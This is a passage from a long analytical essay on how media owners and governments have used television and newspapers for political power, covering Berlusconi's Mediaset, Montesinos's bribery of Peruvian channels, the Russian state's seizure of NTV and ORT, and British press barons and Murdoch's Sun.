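These figures look too high to match the town voting records. The survey's average effect across all ages is 2.9 points, more than three times the effect in those records. The two age groups made up about a fifth of the electorate, so effects of eight to ten points among them would add up to a little under two points overall. The age pattern is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

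Viewing time can't fully explain why the channels affected the votes of some age groups more than others. In a 1983 survey, 22% of children under ten and 17% of people over 55 watched television for five hours a day or more. But so did 16% of those aged 10 to 24, and the channels had no visible effect on how they voted.

Durante and colleagues propose a different mechanism for each group. For the children, they think light entertainment displaced reading and time with other people. In a 2012 international test of adult skills, people who grew up with a stronger signal scored lower by about a quarter of a standard deviation in numeracy and a fifth in literacy, although the literacy result was only weakly significant. They were also 13 points less likely to be interested in politics and 10 points less likely to belong to any association. People who first got the channels at a later age showed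 no comparable decline.

Forza Italia did better among less educated and less engaged voters, so a decline of this kind would have helped it. Berlusconi's way of speaking may have helped too. Durante and colleagues transcribed 38 television appearances by 15 politicians and counted the words that came from a list of basic Italian vocabulary. Berlusconi consistently used simpler language than his competitors. This fits the theory, though it doesn't show that simple words won him the votes.

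The older viewers were already adults when the channels arrived, and their skills did not suffer. They got into the habit of watching Mediaset for entertainment, and when it later began to broadcast slanted news, they watched that too. A stronger early signal made them almost 17 percentage points more likely to rely mainly on Mediaset for news.

Children who were under ten in 1985 were at most about 18 in March 1994, so hardly any of them could vote in Berlusconi's first election. The effect in 1994 must have come mostly from older viewers, who by then had watched up to three years of Mediaset news. The case that entertainment alone had an effect therefore rests on later elections, when the children had grown up and were replacing the older group in the electorate.

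Two rival explanations, that early viewers knew Berlusconi better or were grateful for the programmes, have little support. More than 90% of Italians knew who he was in 1994, and a strong early signal made no difference to whether people knew him. In a 1993 poll, 13% of people named him among those who had done most for Italy, and they were no more common where reception had been good. With only 519 respondents, the poll could easily have missed a modest effect.

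In 2013 the advantage moved to the Five Star Movement, led by the former comedian Beppe Grillo. The party won 25.5% of the vote in its first national election, and its share was half a percentage point higher for each additional standard deviation of early signal. Grillo was a fierce critic of Berlusconi, and his party was closer to the left than to the right. He was also a television personality, and he used simpler language than any other leader in the comparison except Berlusconi.

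If loyalty to Berlusconi had been the cause, these voters should have stayed with him or gone to his allies. It seems more likely that early entertainment television made people receptive to a certain kind of politician, and that a rival could win them over as easily as the owner could. The result comes from one election and is only a little over twice its standard error, so it is much weaker evidence than the results from the five elections before it. Still, it suggests that an owner can change an audience for decades without being able to control which politicians benefit. It also suggests that someone who monitors only the news, and not entertainment such as soap operas or AI-made programs, could miss a political effect altogether.

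### Slanted news and advertising money

In *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses* (2012), Ruben Durante and Brian Knight found that Italian television news favoured Berlusconi's side, and more so when he was in power. After his victory in 2001, the news on RAI, the public broadcaster, moved to the right. Some left-leaning viewers switched from RAI's main channel to RAI 3, which the left traditionally controlled, while right-leaning viewers became more willing to watch RAI. Switching reduced the slant viewers saw but did not eliminate it.

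Readers of partisan newspapers in America seem to have discounted what they read. Barone and colleagues asked whether Italian viewers, who all knew who owned Mediaset, did the same. In their model, a broadcaster always adds a slant, s, to the true quality of its favoured candidate. Careful viewers learn the size of s over the years and subtract all of it. Other viewers subtract only (1 − λ) × s, where λ is the share of the slant they fail to correct for. After many years the slant should have no effect on careful viewers, so if ending it still changes votes, some viewers never learned to correct for it fully.

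Between 2008 and 2012, Italy switched from analogue to digital television area by area, in an order that depended on transmission equipment from the 1950s. The switch brought 78 new free national channels, more than 50 of them from companies with no ties to Berlusconi or the government. In the region of Piedmont, western towns switched about six months before the 2010 regional election and eastern towns about six months after it. Barone and colleagues compared the two areas and found that the switch reduced the vote share of the Berlusconi coalition's candidate by 5.5 to 7.5 percentage points. They estimate that at least one in five people who used digital television changed how they voted.

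The effect was larger in towns with older and less educated voters. In towns with many elderly people, turnout also fell by three points, so some of the lost supporters probably stayed at home instead of switching sides. The evidence comes from one election in one region, and the effect is very large for a six-month change in what people watch. But it agrees with the earlier finding that older viewers relied on Mediaset for their news.

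The two studies are compatible, even though the viewers who left the old channels switched to films, children's programmes and other entertainment, which had helped Berlusconi in the 1980s, rather than to better news. The Piedmont voters were adults, and six months of films will not have changed their literacy, but they did stop hearing slanted reports every evening. Breaking an owner's hold on the news may therefore lose the owner votes even if nobody replaces the slanted news with anything more accurate.

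Political office also brought Berlusconi's company money. *Market-Based Lobbying* (DellaVigna, Durante and colleagues, 2016) examined what firms spent on television advertising from 1993 to 2009, during which he took office three times. Whenever he governed, spending shifted from RAI towards Mediaset, although the two groups' audience shares hardly changed. Firms in heavily regulated industries shifted the most. They were probably trying to please the prime minister by giving business to his company.

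The study estimates that Mediaset made more than €1 billion in extra profit, and that the firms expected regulatory favours worth about €2 billion in return. It has no direct evidence that they received any, and it cannot rule out that they advertised from fear of punishment. Either way, an advertising contract is much harder to recognise as a political payment than a campaign donation is, and no law required anyone to report it as one.

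### Courts, a referendum and four laws

The Constitutional Court was the most persistent check on Berlusconi's television group. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Centro Europa 7 S.r.l. and Di Stefano v. Italy* (2012), the Constitutional Court struck down the rule that let one owner hold a quarter of the national channels, in practice three, in December 1994. It rejected the argument that a strong public broadcaster was enough to balance a dominant private one. This was sensible, given how much influence a prime minister had over RAI, the public broadcaster.

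Parliament responded in 1997 by lowering the concentration limit to 20% of channels, which meant that Rete 4 would have to move to satellite or cable. But the law let existing channels stay where they were until enough households had satellite or cable, and it left the date to a new regulator, which did not set one. In November 2002 the Constitutional Court set the date itself, 31 December 2003. One week before the deadline, Berlusconi's government issued a decree that let Rete 4 carry on.

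Centro Europa 7, a small broadcasting company, and Italian taxpayers bore the losses from the delay, while Mediaset kept Rete 4. Centro Europa 7 won a licence for a national channel in 1999, but the authorities did not give it the frequencies, some of which Rete 4 was using, and it could not broadcast until June 2009. The company, relying on Rete 4's profits, valued its loss at €2.2 billion, but an Italian court awarded it about €1 million. MediaLaws' *Has the never-ending Europa 7 saga finally ended* reports that in 2012 the European Court found that Italy had violated the company's freedom of expression and ordered the state to pay it €10 million.

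The court could strike down a law, but it needed parliament to write a better one and ministers to reassign the frequencies. Berlusconi's opponents did little to help. They governed from 1996 to 2001 and passed the 1997 limit with its open-ended exemption. They returned to power in 2006 with television reform among their priorities, but Mazzoleni and Vigevani (2008) concluded in *La televisione in Europa* that the "Italian anomaly" was not over.

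In June 1995, Italians voted on a referendum proposal to stop any private owner from controlling more than one channel, and 57% rejected it. The vote was a poor test of what people would have chosen after a more balanced campaign, because Berlusconi's three channels reached almost every home and his business depended on the result. Still, many Italians clearly liked the programmes, and the result can be read as consent. It also gave later parliaments a good excuse to leave him alone.

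The equal-airtime law of 2000 regulated campaigns but did not regulate media ownership. It required broadcasters to give parties fair access to political programmes before an election and banned paid political advertisements on national television. Berlusconi could therefore no longer fill his channels with his own advertisements. The law did much less to limit slant between campaigns and did not address entertainment programmes. The effect of early Mediaset reception was about the same in 2001 as in 1994, and slightly larger in 2006 and 2008. However, that effect came from habits formed long before the law, so its persistence does not directly test airtime rules.

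Italy had no law on media owners in government until July 2004, when Berlusconi's second government passed the Frattini law. It barred ministers from managing companies but let them keep owning them. This changed almost nothing for Berlusconi, because Mediaset's managers could know what he wanted, and advertisers could know whom they were paying, without him running the company day to day. DellaVigna and colleagues argue for rules that make politicians sell such businesses, but say they cannot tell whether firms would then find another way to pay politicians.

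The Gasparri law, passed two months earlier, was the government's answer to the Constitutional Court. It kept a 20% limit on channels but relied on digital television to bring in new ones, so that Mediaset's three would become a smaller share of the total. The limit did not take audience size into account. The OSCE counted 14 national channels at the time, so Mediaset had 21% of the channels, just over the limit, but about 45% of the audience. Two more channels from other companies would have brought Mediaset within the limit, even if nobody watched them.

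The OSCE report called the Gasparri law another photocopy and recommended breaking up the duopoly before the move to digital. Vincenzo Zeno-Zencovich, a law professor who supported the reform, said it would split the two big broadcasters' audiences instead of the broadcasters. He was partly right. Mediaset's share of early-evening viewing fell from 40% to 31% between 2008 and 2013, and if Barone and colleagues are correct, the switch to digital cost Berlusconi's side a lot of votes in Piedmont. However, the switch came years after the law's original deadline of 2006, and European legislation required it anyway. The new channels drew people mostly to entertainment, so Italians gained more choice of programmes without necessarily hearing from more sources of news.

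### What removed him

Berlusconi lost office in November 2011 because of the European debt crisis. Investors demanded more than 7% interest on Italian government bonds, he lost his majority in the lower house, and he resigned a few days later. *Panem et circenses*, which uses more than 20,000 hours of news transcripts, finds that political influence changed what television reported during the crisis. Control of the news could help with voters but was of little use with bondholders, who had their own information and could sell at any time.

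In August 2013 Italy's highest criminal court confirmed Silvio Berlusconi's conviction for tax fraud in Mediaset's purchase of film rights. A law passed the year before barred people with sentences like his from parliament, and in November the Senate expelled him. This was the one legal check that clearly removed him from power, and it had nothing to do with how many channels he owned. The removal was temporary, as he won a seat in the European Parliament in 2019 and returned to the Senate in 2022.

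Berlusconi died in June 2023. His family still controls the television group, which took over the German broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1 in 2025. The Euromedia Ownership Monitor (2025) lists the family's holding company, Fininvest, among the few groups that dominate the Italian media.

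## Television bought and seized by governments: Peru and Russia

Berlusconi already owned his channels when he went into politics. Rulers without channels have had to buy or seize them. In the late 1990s, Peru's intelligence service paid the owners of private television channels monthly. In 2000 and 2001, the Russian state took over two national channels from businessmen who had used them to influence its elections.

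### What Montesinos paid

Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990 as a political novice without a real party. He put the national intelligence service under Vladimiro Montesinos, a former army officer who had been a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. Montesinos bribed judges, politicians and media owners to keep Fujimori in power. He demanded receipts and filmed many of the meetings. The films made it dangerous for anyone to turn on him. They could also have ruined Fujimori, so the president could not easily dismiss him.

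*How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to list how much Montesinos paid in bribes from 1998 to 2000, when he was mainly trying to win Fujimori a third term.

| Who took the money | Usual monthly bribe | Total per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judges | $5,000–10,000 for senior judges | about $250,000 |
| Politicians | $5,000–20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000–1.5 million for the three main bribed channels | over $3 million |

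The total for judges is a guess, because many of their receipts are missing. But television cost so much more than everyone else that the missing receipts hardly affect the comparison. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, cost about five times as much as all the opposition politicians together.

Channel 2's owners signed a contract that gave Montesinos control of their news for $500,000 a month. They agreed to let him review each day's news before it went out, and to get his written approval before mentioning any candidate. At the start of each month they gave him a letter of credit for the same amount, which he destroyed once they had done their part. If he paid late, he owed them 1% a day, rising to 5% after a week. No court was likely to enforce such a contract, but the owners had a reason to keep to it because they would lose all later payments if they broke it.

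Montesinos paid tabloids $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline. He also offered favours, such as help with lawsuits and debts, and steered state advertising towards friendly outlets. Hungary's government later used state advertising in the same way on a larger scale.

Fujimori's Peru came close to being an informational autocracy, a regime that keeps power mainly by shaping what citizens believe, with little open violence. It fell short because Montesinos also ran death squads, which mostly targeted peasants and students.

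### Why owners cost more than judges

The television channels were heavily in debt, which is reportedly why their owners took the money at all. This weakens the obvious explanation, that the owners were too rich to be interested in a few thousand dollars. McMillan and Zoido think two other things mattered more.

First, Montesinos needed only some of the politicians but all of the big channels. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch sides and five more to stay where they were and inform on their colleagues. If one asked for too much, he could try somebody else, because he needed only 17 out of 69. On the Supreme Court he needed three judges out of five. He had no such choice with television, because buying the loyalty of four channels did not stop a fifth from speaking out.

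The second is that more was at stake with television. People who are angry with a government often protest only if they expect others to join them. When a scandal is on television, viewers learn about it and also learn that everyone else knows. About 95% of households in Lima had a television, while the best-selling serious newspaper had around 600,000 readers in a country of 28 million. Judges and opposition politicians also depend on publicity. In one recording, Montesinos said that an opposition candidate's press conference "never existed" because no channel had shown it.

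McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government, because Montesinos paid the most to remove it. I would be more careful with the word "strongest". If their own bargaining argument is right, a judge was cheap partly because Montesinos could bribe other judges instead, so the low price doesn't show that courts were a weak check. The prices also reflect what Montesinos believed about television, and he may have overestimated its influence, as Hugenberg's contemporaries overestimated that of newspapers.

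### The owner who refused

Baruch Ivcher, an Israeli-born businessman with Peruvian citizenship, was the majority owner of Channel 2. He supported the government at first, but in 1997 his channel reported that the intelligence service had tortured its own agents for talking to the press. It also used Montesinos's tax returns to show that he earned far more than his salary. Ivcher later said he had turned down an offer of $19 million for a veto over the channel's news.

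The government then took away his citizenship. Peruvian law did not allow foreigners to own television channels, so a compliant judge handed control to the minority shareholders, who were loyal to Montesinos. The nationality rule, which most people would regard as a safeguard against outside influence, gave the government a legal way to remove an owner it disliked.

The seizure caused the government political trouble at home and abroad. People demonstrated in Lima, the country's bishops objected, and the US House of Representatives passed a resolution condemning Peru. When the Inter-American Court of Human Rights took up the case, Fujimori withdrew Peru from its jurisdiction. The government also still had to pay to use the channel. The new owners later signed the contract for $500,000 a month.

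### One cable channel and one tape

Montesinos never bought Channel N, a cable news channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers. It belonged to the family that published *El Comercio*, a newspaper founded in 1839. The family may have cared too much about its reputation to sell, and Montesinos seems to have thought the channel too small to worry about.

In May 2000 Fujimori won a third term in an election widely seen as rigged. On 14 September two opposition congressmen released a videotape that Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken from his office. It showed Montesinos paying Alberto Kouri, an opposition congressman, $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos told the television owners to play the story down and reminded them that if he fell, they would too. Channel N showed the tape repeatedly. Activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable, and soon the bribed channels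 were showing it as well. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

A scandal on television doesn't always bring down a government. In Ukraine, also in 2000, an opposition politician released recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate the vote. Thousands of people protested, but Kuchma stayed in office. McMillan and Zoido point out that Peru's economy had been weak for three years and that the rigged election had already led to street protests. The tape was also unusually hard to deny, whereas Montesinos had always been able to deny newspapers' accusations of corruption and accuse somebody else.

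### A model of how governments buy silence

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, set out the theory behind the earlier example of ten owners who each want the full price of a scoop. It works in four steps:

1. An incumbent is either good or bad. If the incumbent is bad, the media may find proof. They cannot invent it.
2. The incumbent sees what they have found and offers each outlet something to keep quiet.
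3. Each outlet accepts or publishes. Those that publish share an audience worth *a*, so an outlet that publishes alone gets all of it.
4. Voters decide. If even one outlet has published, they all know, and the incumbent loses.

Suppose there are four channels and the story is worth $4 million. The incumbent has no reason to pay any channel unless all of them will accept, so a channel that receives an offer can infer that the others will stay quiet. It could then earn the full $4 million by running the story alone, so each channel demands that much instead of the $1 million it would earn if all four ran the story.

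It may also cost the incumbent more than $4 million to give an owner $4 million worth of benefit, for example because an open subsidy could lead to prosecution. Besley and Prat call this the transaction cost, τ. If τ is 1.5, each channel costs $6 million. With *n* channels, and with staying in office worth *r* to the incumbent, buying silence pays when

n × τ × a < r

If *r* is $20 million, the results are:

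| Channels | τ | Cost of silence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.5 | $24 million | free |
| 3 | 1.5 | $18 million | captured |
| 4 | 1.0 | $16 million | captured |

Either a single merger, from four owners to three, or a fall in τ is enough to change the outcome. τ might fall if the owners also ran construction companies that wanted state contracts. The outcome depends on how many independent decisions to publish there are, so outlets with the same owner should count as one, and perhaps so should outlets that rely on the same AI model.

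Unlike the media power index, this model doesn't depend on voters being naive. When the press is captured, voters hear nothing bad about any government, so they can't infer anything from silence. They keep the incumbent because they have no reason to think the challenger is better. If 40% of incumbents are bad and a free press finds proof against half of those, one government in five loses office, compared with none when the press is captured.

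Besley and Prat also let new outlets enter the market, and find that a captured industry can have more outlets than a free one. In one example, there is an even chance of a scandal and a channel costs $900,000 to start. Honest competition would support two channels, each earning $1 million on average. But the incumbent can afford to silence three, and a bribed channel earns $2 million on average, so a third opens to collect the bribe.

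The incumbent can bribe an outlet with an exclusive interview instead of cash. Such an interview loses value as more outlets get one, so here too a larger number of outlets makes capture harder.

Besley and Prat compared 88 countries and found that leaders had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state owned at least 30% of the market among the top five newspapers, and 5.2 years elsewhere. As with the similar figures on concentration, the difference could arise because long-serving leaders acquire newspapers.

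### Does the model fit Peru?

Montesinos behaved much as the model predicts. He bought only a few more politicians than he needed, but tried to get every broadcaster. He could also afford it. Prosecutors in Lima estimated that the Fujimori government stole about $600 million, or roughly $5 million a month over ten years, while television cost a little over $3 million a month. The amount stolen is a very crude estimate of what office was worth, but it is more than television cost, which is consistent with the model.

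The prices fit the model less well. In the model, every outlet costs the same because a story in any of them reaches every voter. Montesinos paid Channel 4 three times as much as Channel 2, and explained in a recording that *El Comercio* printed 80,000 copies while Channel 4 reached two million people.

The bigger problem for the model is that several outlets stayed free the whole time. The newspapers *El Comercio* and *La República* and the magazine *Caretas* kept criticising the government despite libel suits and death threats. Under the model, paying the television channels was a waste of money while these outlets could still publish, yet the payments seem to have worked for years.

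I think the difference lies in the evidence the free outlets had. The model covers only stories that come with proof, and before September 2000 the newspapers mostly had allegations. Most Peruvians never read them, and those who did could not be sure who was lying. Control of the largest channels may be enough to contain stories like that. Once there was a tape, the size of the outlet that showed it first mattered much less, and Montesinos's way of counting viewers misled him.

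### Two Russian owners and two elections

Russia's television owners had much more political ambition than Peru's. Boris Berezovsky controlled ORT, the channel with the widest reach, although the state held 51% of its shares. Vladimir Gusinsky's company Media-Most owned NTV, which had built its reputation on critical reporting from the first war in Chechnya.

At the start of 1996, President Boris Yeltsin was polling far behind the Communist leader, Gennady Zyuganov. Both owners wanted to keep the Communists out, and their channels campaigned for Yeltsin alongside the state channel RTR. NTV's president, Igor Malashenko, joined Yeltsin's campaign team without leaving the channel. When Yeltsin had a heart attack shortly before the second round, television did not report it. He won by 54% to 40%.

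Gusinsky's main reward was airtime. NTV had shared its frequency with an educational broadcaster, and after the election Yeltsin gave NTV the whole day. Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, also bought a stake in NTV and later guaranteed loans to Media-Most.

Berezovsky received much of his reward in advance. In late 1995 the government borrowed money from a few businessmen, with shares in state companies as security. Hardly anyone expected it to repay them, so the lenders would probably keep the shares unless the Communists won and canceled the deals. Berezovsky and his younger associate Roman Abramovich gained control of the oil company Sibneft this way for about $100 million. Abramovich sold it to Gazprom in 2005 for $13 billion, according to Kyiv Post's *Abramovich defeats unreliable Berezovsky in court*. Berezovsky also became deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council in October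 1996.

Nobody can say how many votes television brought Yeltsin. All three big channels supported him and most Russians could watch at least one of them, so there was no unexposed group to compare with viewers. Many voters would also have feared a return of the Communists even without NTV's coverage.

By the parliamentary election of December 1999, the two owners were on opposite sides. ORT backed Unity, a party the Kremlin had created only about three months earlier and that Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, supported. Its presenter Sergei Dorenko attacked Unity's rivals, Yevgeny Primakov and Moscow mayor Yuri Luzhkov, week after week. NTV favoured the opposition.

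### What NTV did to the vote in 1999

NTV's signal reached about three-quarters of Russia's population. Its transmitters had belonged to a Soviet educational channel, so their location had little to do with politics in the 1990s. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) used this as a natural experiment, comparing election results in places with and without NTV after adjusting for other differences.

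Access to NTV lowered the vote for Unity, the government party, by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. It also lowered turnout by 3.8 points, perhaps because some people who would have voted for Unity stayed at home. In survey data, people who watched NTV were also more likely to vote for the opposition, even after adjusting for how they had planned to vote a month earlier.

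DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey lists a much smaller effect for NTV, 2.2 points, probably because it used an earlier version of this research. The later figures are very large for a single channel. Unity won 23.3% of the vote, just behind the Communists with 24.3%. If NTV's effect was the same everywhere, Unity would have won about 30% without the channel and finished first.

NTV was independent of the government, but its owner had favourites of his own, so it is a little misleading to read this effect as that of independent news. The study can't show whether ORT helped Unity as much, since almost everyone received ORT. Putin was becoming very popular during the second war in Chechnya, so Unity might have done well without Dorenko.

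Unity's success still made Putin the clear favourite to succeed Yeltsin, who resigned on the last day of 1999. Putin won the presidential election in March 2000.

### How the state got both channels

The Committee to Protect Journalists noted in *European Court of Human Rights condemns Russia in media case* (2004) that NTV's news kept criticising the government, particularly over Chechnya. The court's judgment, *Case of Gusinskiy v. Russia* (2004), describes in detail how the state responded.

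In 2000 Media-Most was in a dispute with Gazprom over its debts. After Gazprom broke off the talks, special units of the prosecutor's office and the security service searched Media-Most's offices. In June prosecutors summoned Gusinsky as a witness in another case, and when he arrived they arrested him on suspicion of fraud over a broadcasting licence. He spent three days in prison.

While Gusinsky was there, the acting press minister, Mikhail Lesin, offered to drop the charges against him if he sold Media-Most to Gazprom at a price Gazprom would set. Gusinsky signed the contract on 20 July. An annex, which Lesin also signed, promised Gusinsky an end to the prosecution and freedom to leave Russia. In return, he and his executives had to give up any public statements that would discredit state institutions. Six days later the investigator closed the case, partly on the ground that Gusinsky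 had "voluntarily" transferred his shares to a state-controlled company. Gusinsky left the country the same day.

Media-Most then refused to carry out the agreement because Gusinsky had signed it under duress. In September Gazprom asked prosecutors to investigate the loans it had guaranteed, and they opened a second fraud case. Spanish police arrested Gusinsky in December, but a Spanish court refused to extradite him. In April 2001 Gazprom used its shares to replace NTV's board, and its guards took over the studios.

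The European Court accepted that an objective observer might have suspected Gusinsky of fraud over the licence, but it ruled that his detention had been unlawful and that the authorities had used it partly to pressure him in a business deal. A prosecution can therefore have some basis and still be a means of taking a television channel. By the time of the ruling, Gazprom had run NTV for three years. The court awarded Gusinsky €88,000 in costs.

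Berezovsky soon fell out with Putin as well. In August 2000 ORT attacked the president's handling of the loss of the submarine *Kursk*. Berezovsky then published a letter saying a Kremlin official had told him to give up his ORT shares or follow Gusinsky to prison. He left Russia that autumn, and in December the authorities jailed his associate Nikolai Glushkov. Abramovich, who was on good terms with the Kremlin, bought the 49% stake in ORT for $170 million, a figure given by The Moscow Times (2012).

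The evidence of coercion is weaker here than in Gusinsky's case. Berezovsky later sued Abramovich in London, claiming that threats, including one to keep Glushkov in prison, had forced him to sell his interest in Sibneft for $1.3 billion, far less than it was worth (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2012). *Boris Berezovsky v Roman Abramovich* (2012), a summary by the London barristers' chambers Maitland Chambers, reports that the judge found Abramovich had made no such threats. She found that the money was a last payment for what Abramovich saw as his debt to Berezovsky and a partner for their protection, not the price of any shares. If she was right, Berezovsky's political influence, much of which came from ORT, had been worth more than a billion dollars to Abramovich's business.

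Many of NTV's journalists moved to TV-6, a smaller channel that Berezovsky still controlled. One of its minority shareholders was a pension fund tied to Lukoil, an oil company partly owned by the state. The fund asked the courts to liquidate TV-6 because the channel's debts exceeded its assets. The courts agreed, and TV-6 went off the air in January 2002.

### Why the owners could not restrain the president

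Berezovsky and Gusinsky could offer a candidate votes, but a newly elected president would not need votes for another four years. The state could use its prosecutors, tax inspectors and creditors against an owner at any time. The two owners were also rivals who had just backed opposing sides in an election, so neither had much reason to defend the other.

The rewards Gusinsky and Berezovsky had received earlier made them weaker still. Gazprom's investment and guarantees had helped Gusinsky's NTV grow, and they later allowed Gazprom to take it over. The state had left Berezovsky in charge of ORT but kept most of the shares. Both men had also made their fortunes early in privatisation, when the law was unclear and few large deals would have survived a prosecutor's scrutiny.

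Besley and Prat assume that a government has to pay for silence. If it can also seize a channel, it will presumably choose whichever is easier. Seizing Ivcher's channel caused so much trouble that Montesinos went back to paying. In Russia seizure was easier, because Putin was popular, the economy was growing, and a takeover by Gazprom could pass for debt collection. Thousands of people rallied for NTV in Moscow in the spring of 2001 but failed to stop the takeover. Having many independent owners makes the media harder to capture only if each owner is also hard to remove.

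Debt made owners easier to control in both countries. It led Peru's broadcasters to take bribes, and it gave Gazprom a reason to take over NTV that was officially unrelated to journalism. By contrast, *El Comercio*, whose owners also ran Channel N, was financially healthy.

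## British press owners and Rupert Murdoch

Russia's television owners lost their channels once a president decided he no longer needed them. British press owners have had much less to fear from the state, and could attack a party leader for years without risking prison. In 1930 and 1931 two of them, Lord Beaverbrook of the *Daily Express* and Lord Rothermere of the *Daily Mail*, ran their own candidates to try to bring down Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader, but failed. Rupert Murdoch, who came to Britain from Australia in the late 1960s, has never founded a party or stood for office, yet leaders of both main parties have courted him.

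### Beaverbrook and Rothermere against Baldwin

Ministers had already tried to restrain press owners by giving them government jobs. David Lloyd George became prime minister in 1916 with help from Rothermere's brother, Lord Northcliffe. According to The Conversation, he then gave Northcliffe posts with little power, which made it awkward for Northcliffe to attack the government. Beaverbrook, a Canadian financier, joined the cabinet in 1918 as head of propaganda. He left within months, after the *Express* threatened to oppose Lloyd George at the next election unless he backed tariffs to protect the empire's trade.

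In 1929 Beaverbrook took up the same cause again. He launched the Empire Free Trade Crusade to demand free trade within the British Empire and a tariff wall against everybody else. Rothermere had the United Empire Party, and the two campaigns worked together. Baldwin, who had just lost a general election, would not go as far as they wanted, so they ran candidates against his.

| By-election | Owners' candidate | Conservative | Winner |
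| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bromley, September 1930 | 24.1% | 32.4% | Conservative |
| Paddington South, October 1930 | 37.4% | 34.3% | Owners' candidate |
| Islington East, February 1931 | 27.2% | 23.5% | Labour |
| Westminster St George's, March 1931 | 40.1% | 59.9% | Conservative |

These were good results for a new party, and they nearly ended Baldwin's leadership. In Islington the split on the right let Labour keep a seat it had expected to lose. The Conservatives' first choice for St George's then withdrew, saying he could not defend his leader. On 1 March Baldwin led Neville Chamberlain, a senior colleague, to believe he would resign at once, but another colleague talked him out of it that evening.

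On 17 March, two days before the St George's vote, Baldwin attacked the owners in a speech at the Queen's Hall in London. He said their papers were "engines of propaganda" for the wishes of two men, who wanted "power without responsibility – the prerogative of the harlot". His cousin Rudyard Kipling had supplied the phrase. The Conservative candidate, Duff Cooper, beat the owners' candidate, the industrialist Sir Ernest Petter, by 5,710 votes.

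Even this defeat did not prove that the papers were powerless. Labour had won 6,294 votes in the seat in 1929 and did not stand this time. If all of those voters had backed Petter, he would still have needed about 5,200 more votes to reach his total of 11,532. Turnout hardly changed, so most of those 5,200 probably came from people who had voted Conservative in 1929, and the number equals nearly a quarter of the party's vote that year. Some of these voters no doubt disliked Baldwin regardless of what the *Daily Mail* printed.

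Taking votes from the Conservatives was much easier than replacing them. The campaign did best in safe Conservative seats in and around London, and anywhere else it risked electing the Conservatives' opponents. In Bromley the Liberals came within 1,606 votes of winning. It was also hard to win support for the policy, because a tariff on foreign food meant more expensive food, and Canada in particular had doubts about tariffs against the United States. In a speech, Baldwin then turned the St George's by-election into a vote on whether two newspaper owners should choose the Conservative leader. Nobody can say how many votes the speech changed, but Baldwin had told readers what the papers wanted from them, which gave them a reason to discount the coverage.

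A reviewer of a Beaverbrook biography in the London Review of Books calls the evidence that the press barons swayed voters "thin", and argues that they had power because politicians believed they did. The owners believed it too. In 1923 Rothermere wrote to Beaverbrook that if the prime minister, Andrew Bonar Law, "places himself in my hands", Rothermere would get him re-elected. In 1945 Beaverbrook helped to run Winston Churchill's election campaign, and his papers announced a coming triumph shortly before Labour won by a landslide.

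The owners' party did not fight the autumn 1931 general election, and its one MP joined the Conservatives. The new government introduced tariffs the following year, after the depression had changed many politicians' minds. Beaverbrook therefore got part of the policy he wanted, but from a government in which Baldwin was a leading figure.

### How Murdoch deals with governments

Murdoch bought the *Sun*, a failing daily, in 1969 and turned it into Britain's best-selling newspaper. In 1981 he bought *The Times* and the *Sunday Times*. Newspaper mergers of that size normally went to the monopolies commission, but Margaret Thatcher's government waived the inquiry, saying the papers were losing money. Murdoch had lunched privately with Thatcher a few weeks earlier, but the public did not learn of it until 2012. He became a US citizen in 1985 because US law barred foreigners from controlling television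 stations.

Murdoch's papers are politically valuable mainly because they can change sides. A party has little reason to reward a paper that will support it anyway, and none to court one that never will. In 1995 Tony Blair, the new Labour leader, flew to Hayman Island in Australia to speak at a conference of Murdoch's executives. In March 1997, the day after the Conservative prime minister John Major called an election, the *Sun* endorsed Blair. Ladd and Lenz (2009), in *Exploiting a Rare Communication Shift to Document the Persuasive Power*, cite published accounts that Murdoch ordered the switch himself, to the discomfort of the paper's political editor. According to these accounts, Blair had assured Murdoch that his views on European integration were moderate and had offered friendly regulation.

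Nobody has produced a written bargain, and Murdoch told a public inquiry in 2012 that he had never asked a prime minister for anything. He may not have needed to ask, because a politician who wants the *Sun*'s support can read its editorials and work out what would please its owner.

At every general election since 1979, the *Sun* has endorsed the party that came first, switching sides in 1997, 2010 and 2024. This could mean that the paper decides elections or that its owner is good at picking winners.

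The *Sun* remained hostile to the European Union throughout the years when it supported Labour. Murdoch could offer a government his endorsement while his paper kept pushing that government, and its voters, towards what he wanted on Europe. Beaverbrook, by contrast, had to break with the Conservatives to press for his tariff.

### The papers that changed sides in 1997

The switch also gave researchers a rare chance to measure a newspaper's influence, because most papers support the same party for decades. Ladd and Lenz used survey interviews with the same people, conducted four times between 1992 and 1996 and again after the 1997 election. Of these people, 211 had been reading one of four papers that switched to Labour, mostly the *Sun*. The other 1,382 read a different paper or none.

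Labour's share of the vote rose from 32.2% to 43.0% among people who didn't read the switching papers, and from 38.9% to 58.3% among those who did, an increase 8.6 points larger. Ladd and Lenz then matched each reader with a similar person who read none of the four papers, using past votes, class, age, views and many other characteristics, and found an effect of 10.4 points. The estimates ranged from about 13 to 26 points for people who had read a switching paper at every interview, and from 6 to 13 points for *Sun* readers alone.

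These figures imply a persuasion rate of about 17%, assuming that every reader got the message and nobody else did. Without the switch, Labour's share among the readers would have been 58.3 − 8.6, or 49.7%, so 50.3% of them were still open to persuasion, and 8.6 / 0.503 is about 17%. The matched estimate gives a rate of 20%. Both rates are within the usual range for partisan news.

In 1996 the *Sun*'s readers were no more inclined to switch to Labour than other people were, which counts against the objection that the paper saw its readers moving to Labour and followed them. They moved towards Labour more than others did only between the 1996 interview and the election. Another 120 people had read one of the four papers earlier but had stopped by 1996, and they did not move towards Labour any more than anyone else. The readers could still have changed their minds in the few months before the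 endorsement, although it is hard to see why only they would have done so.

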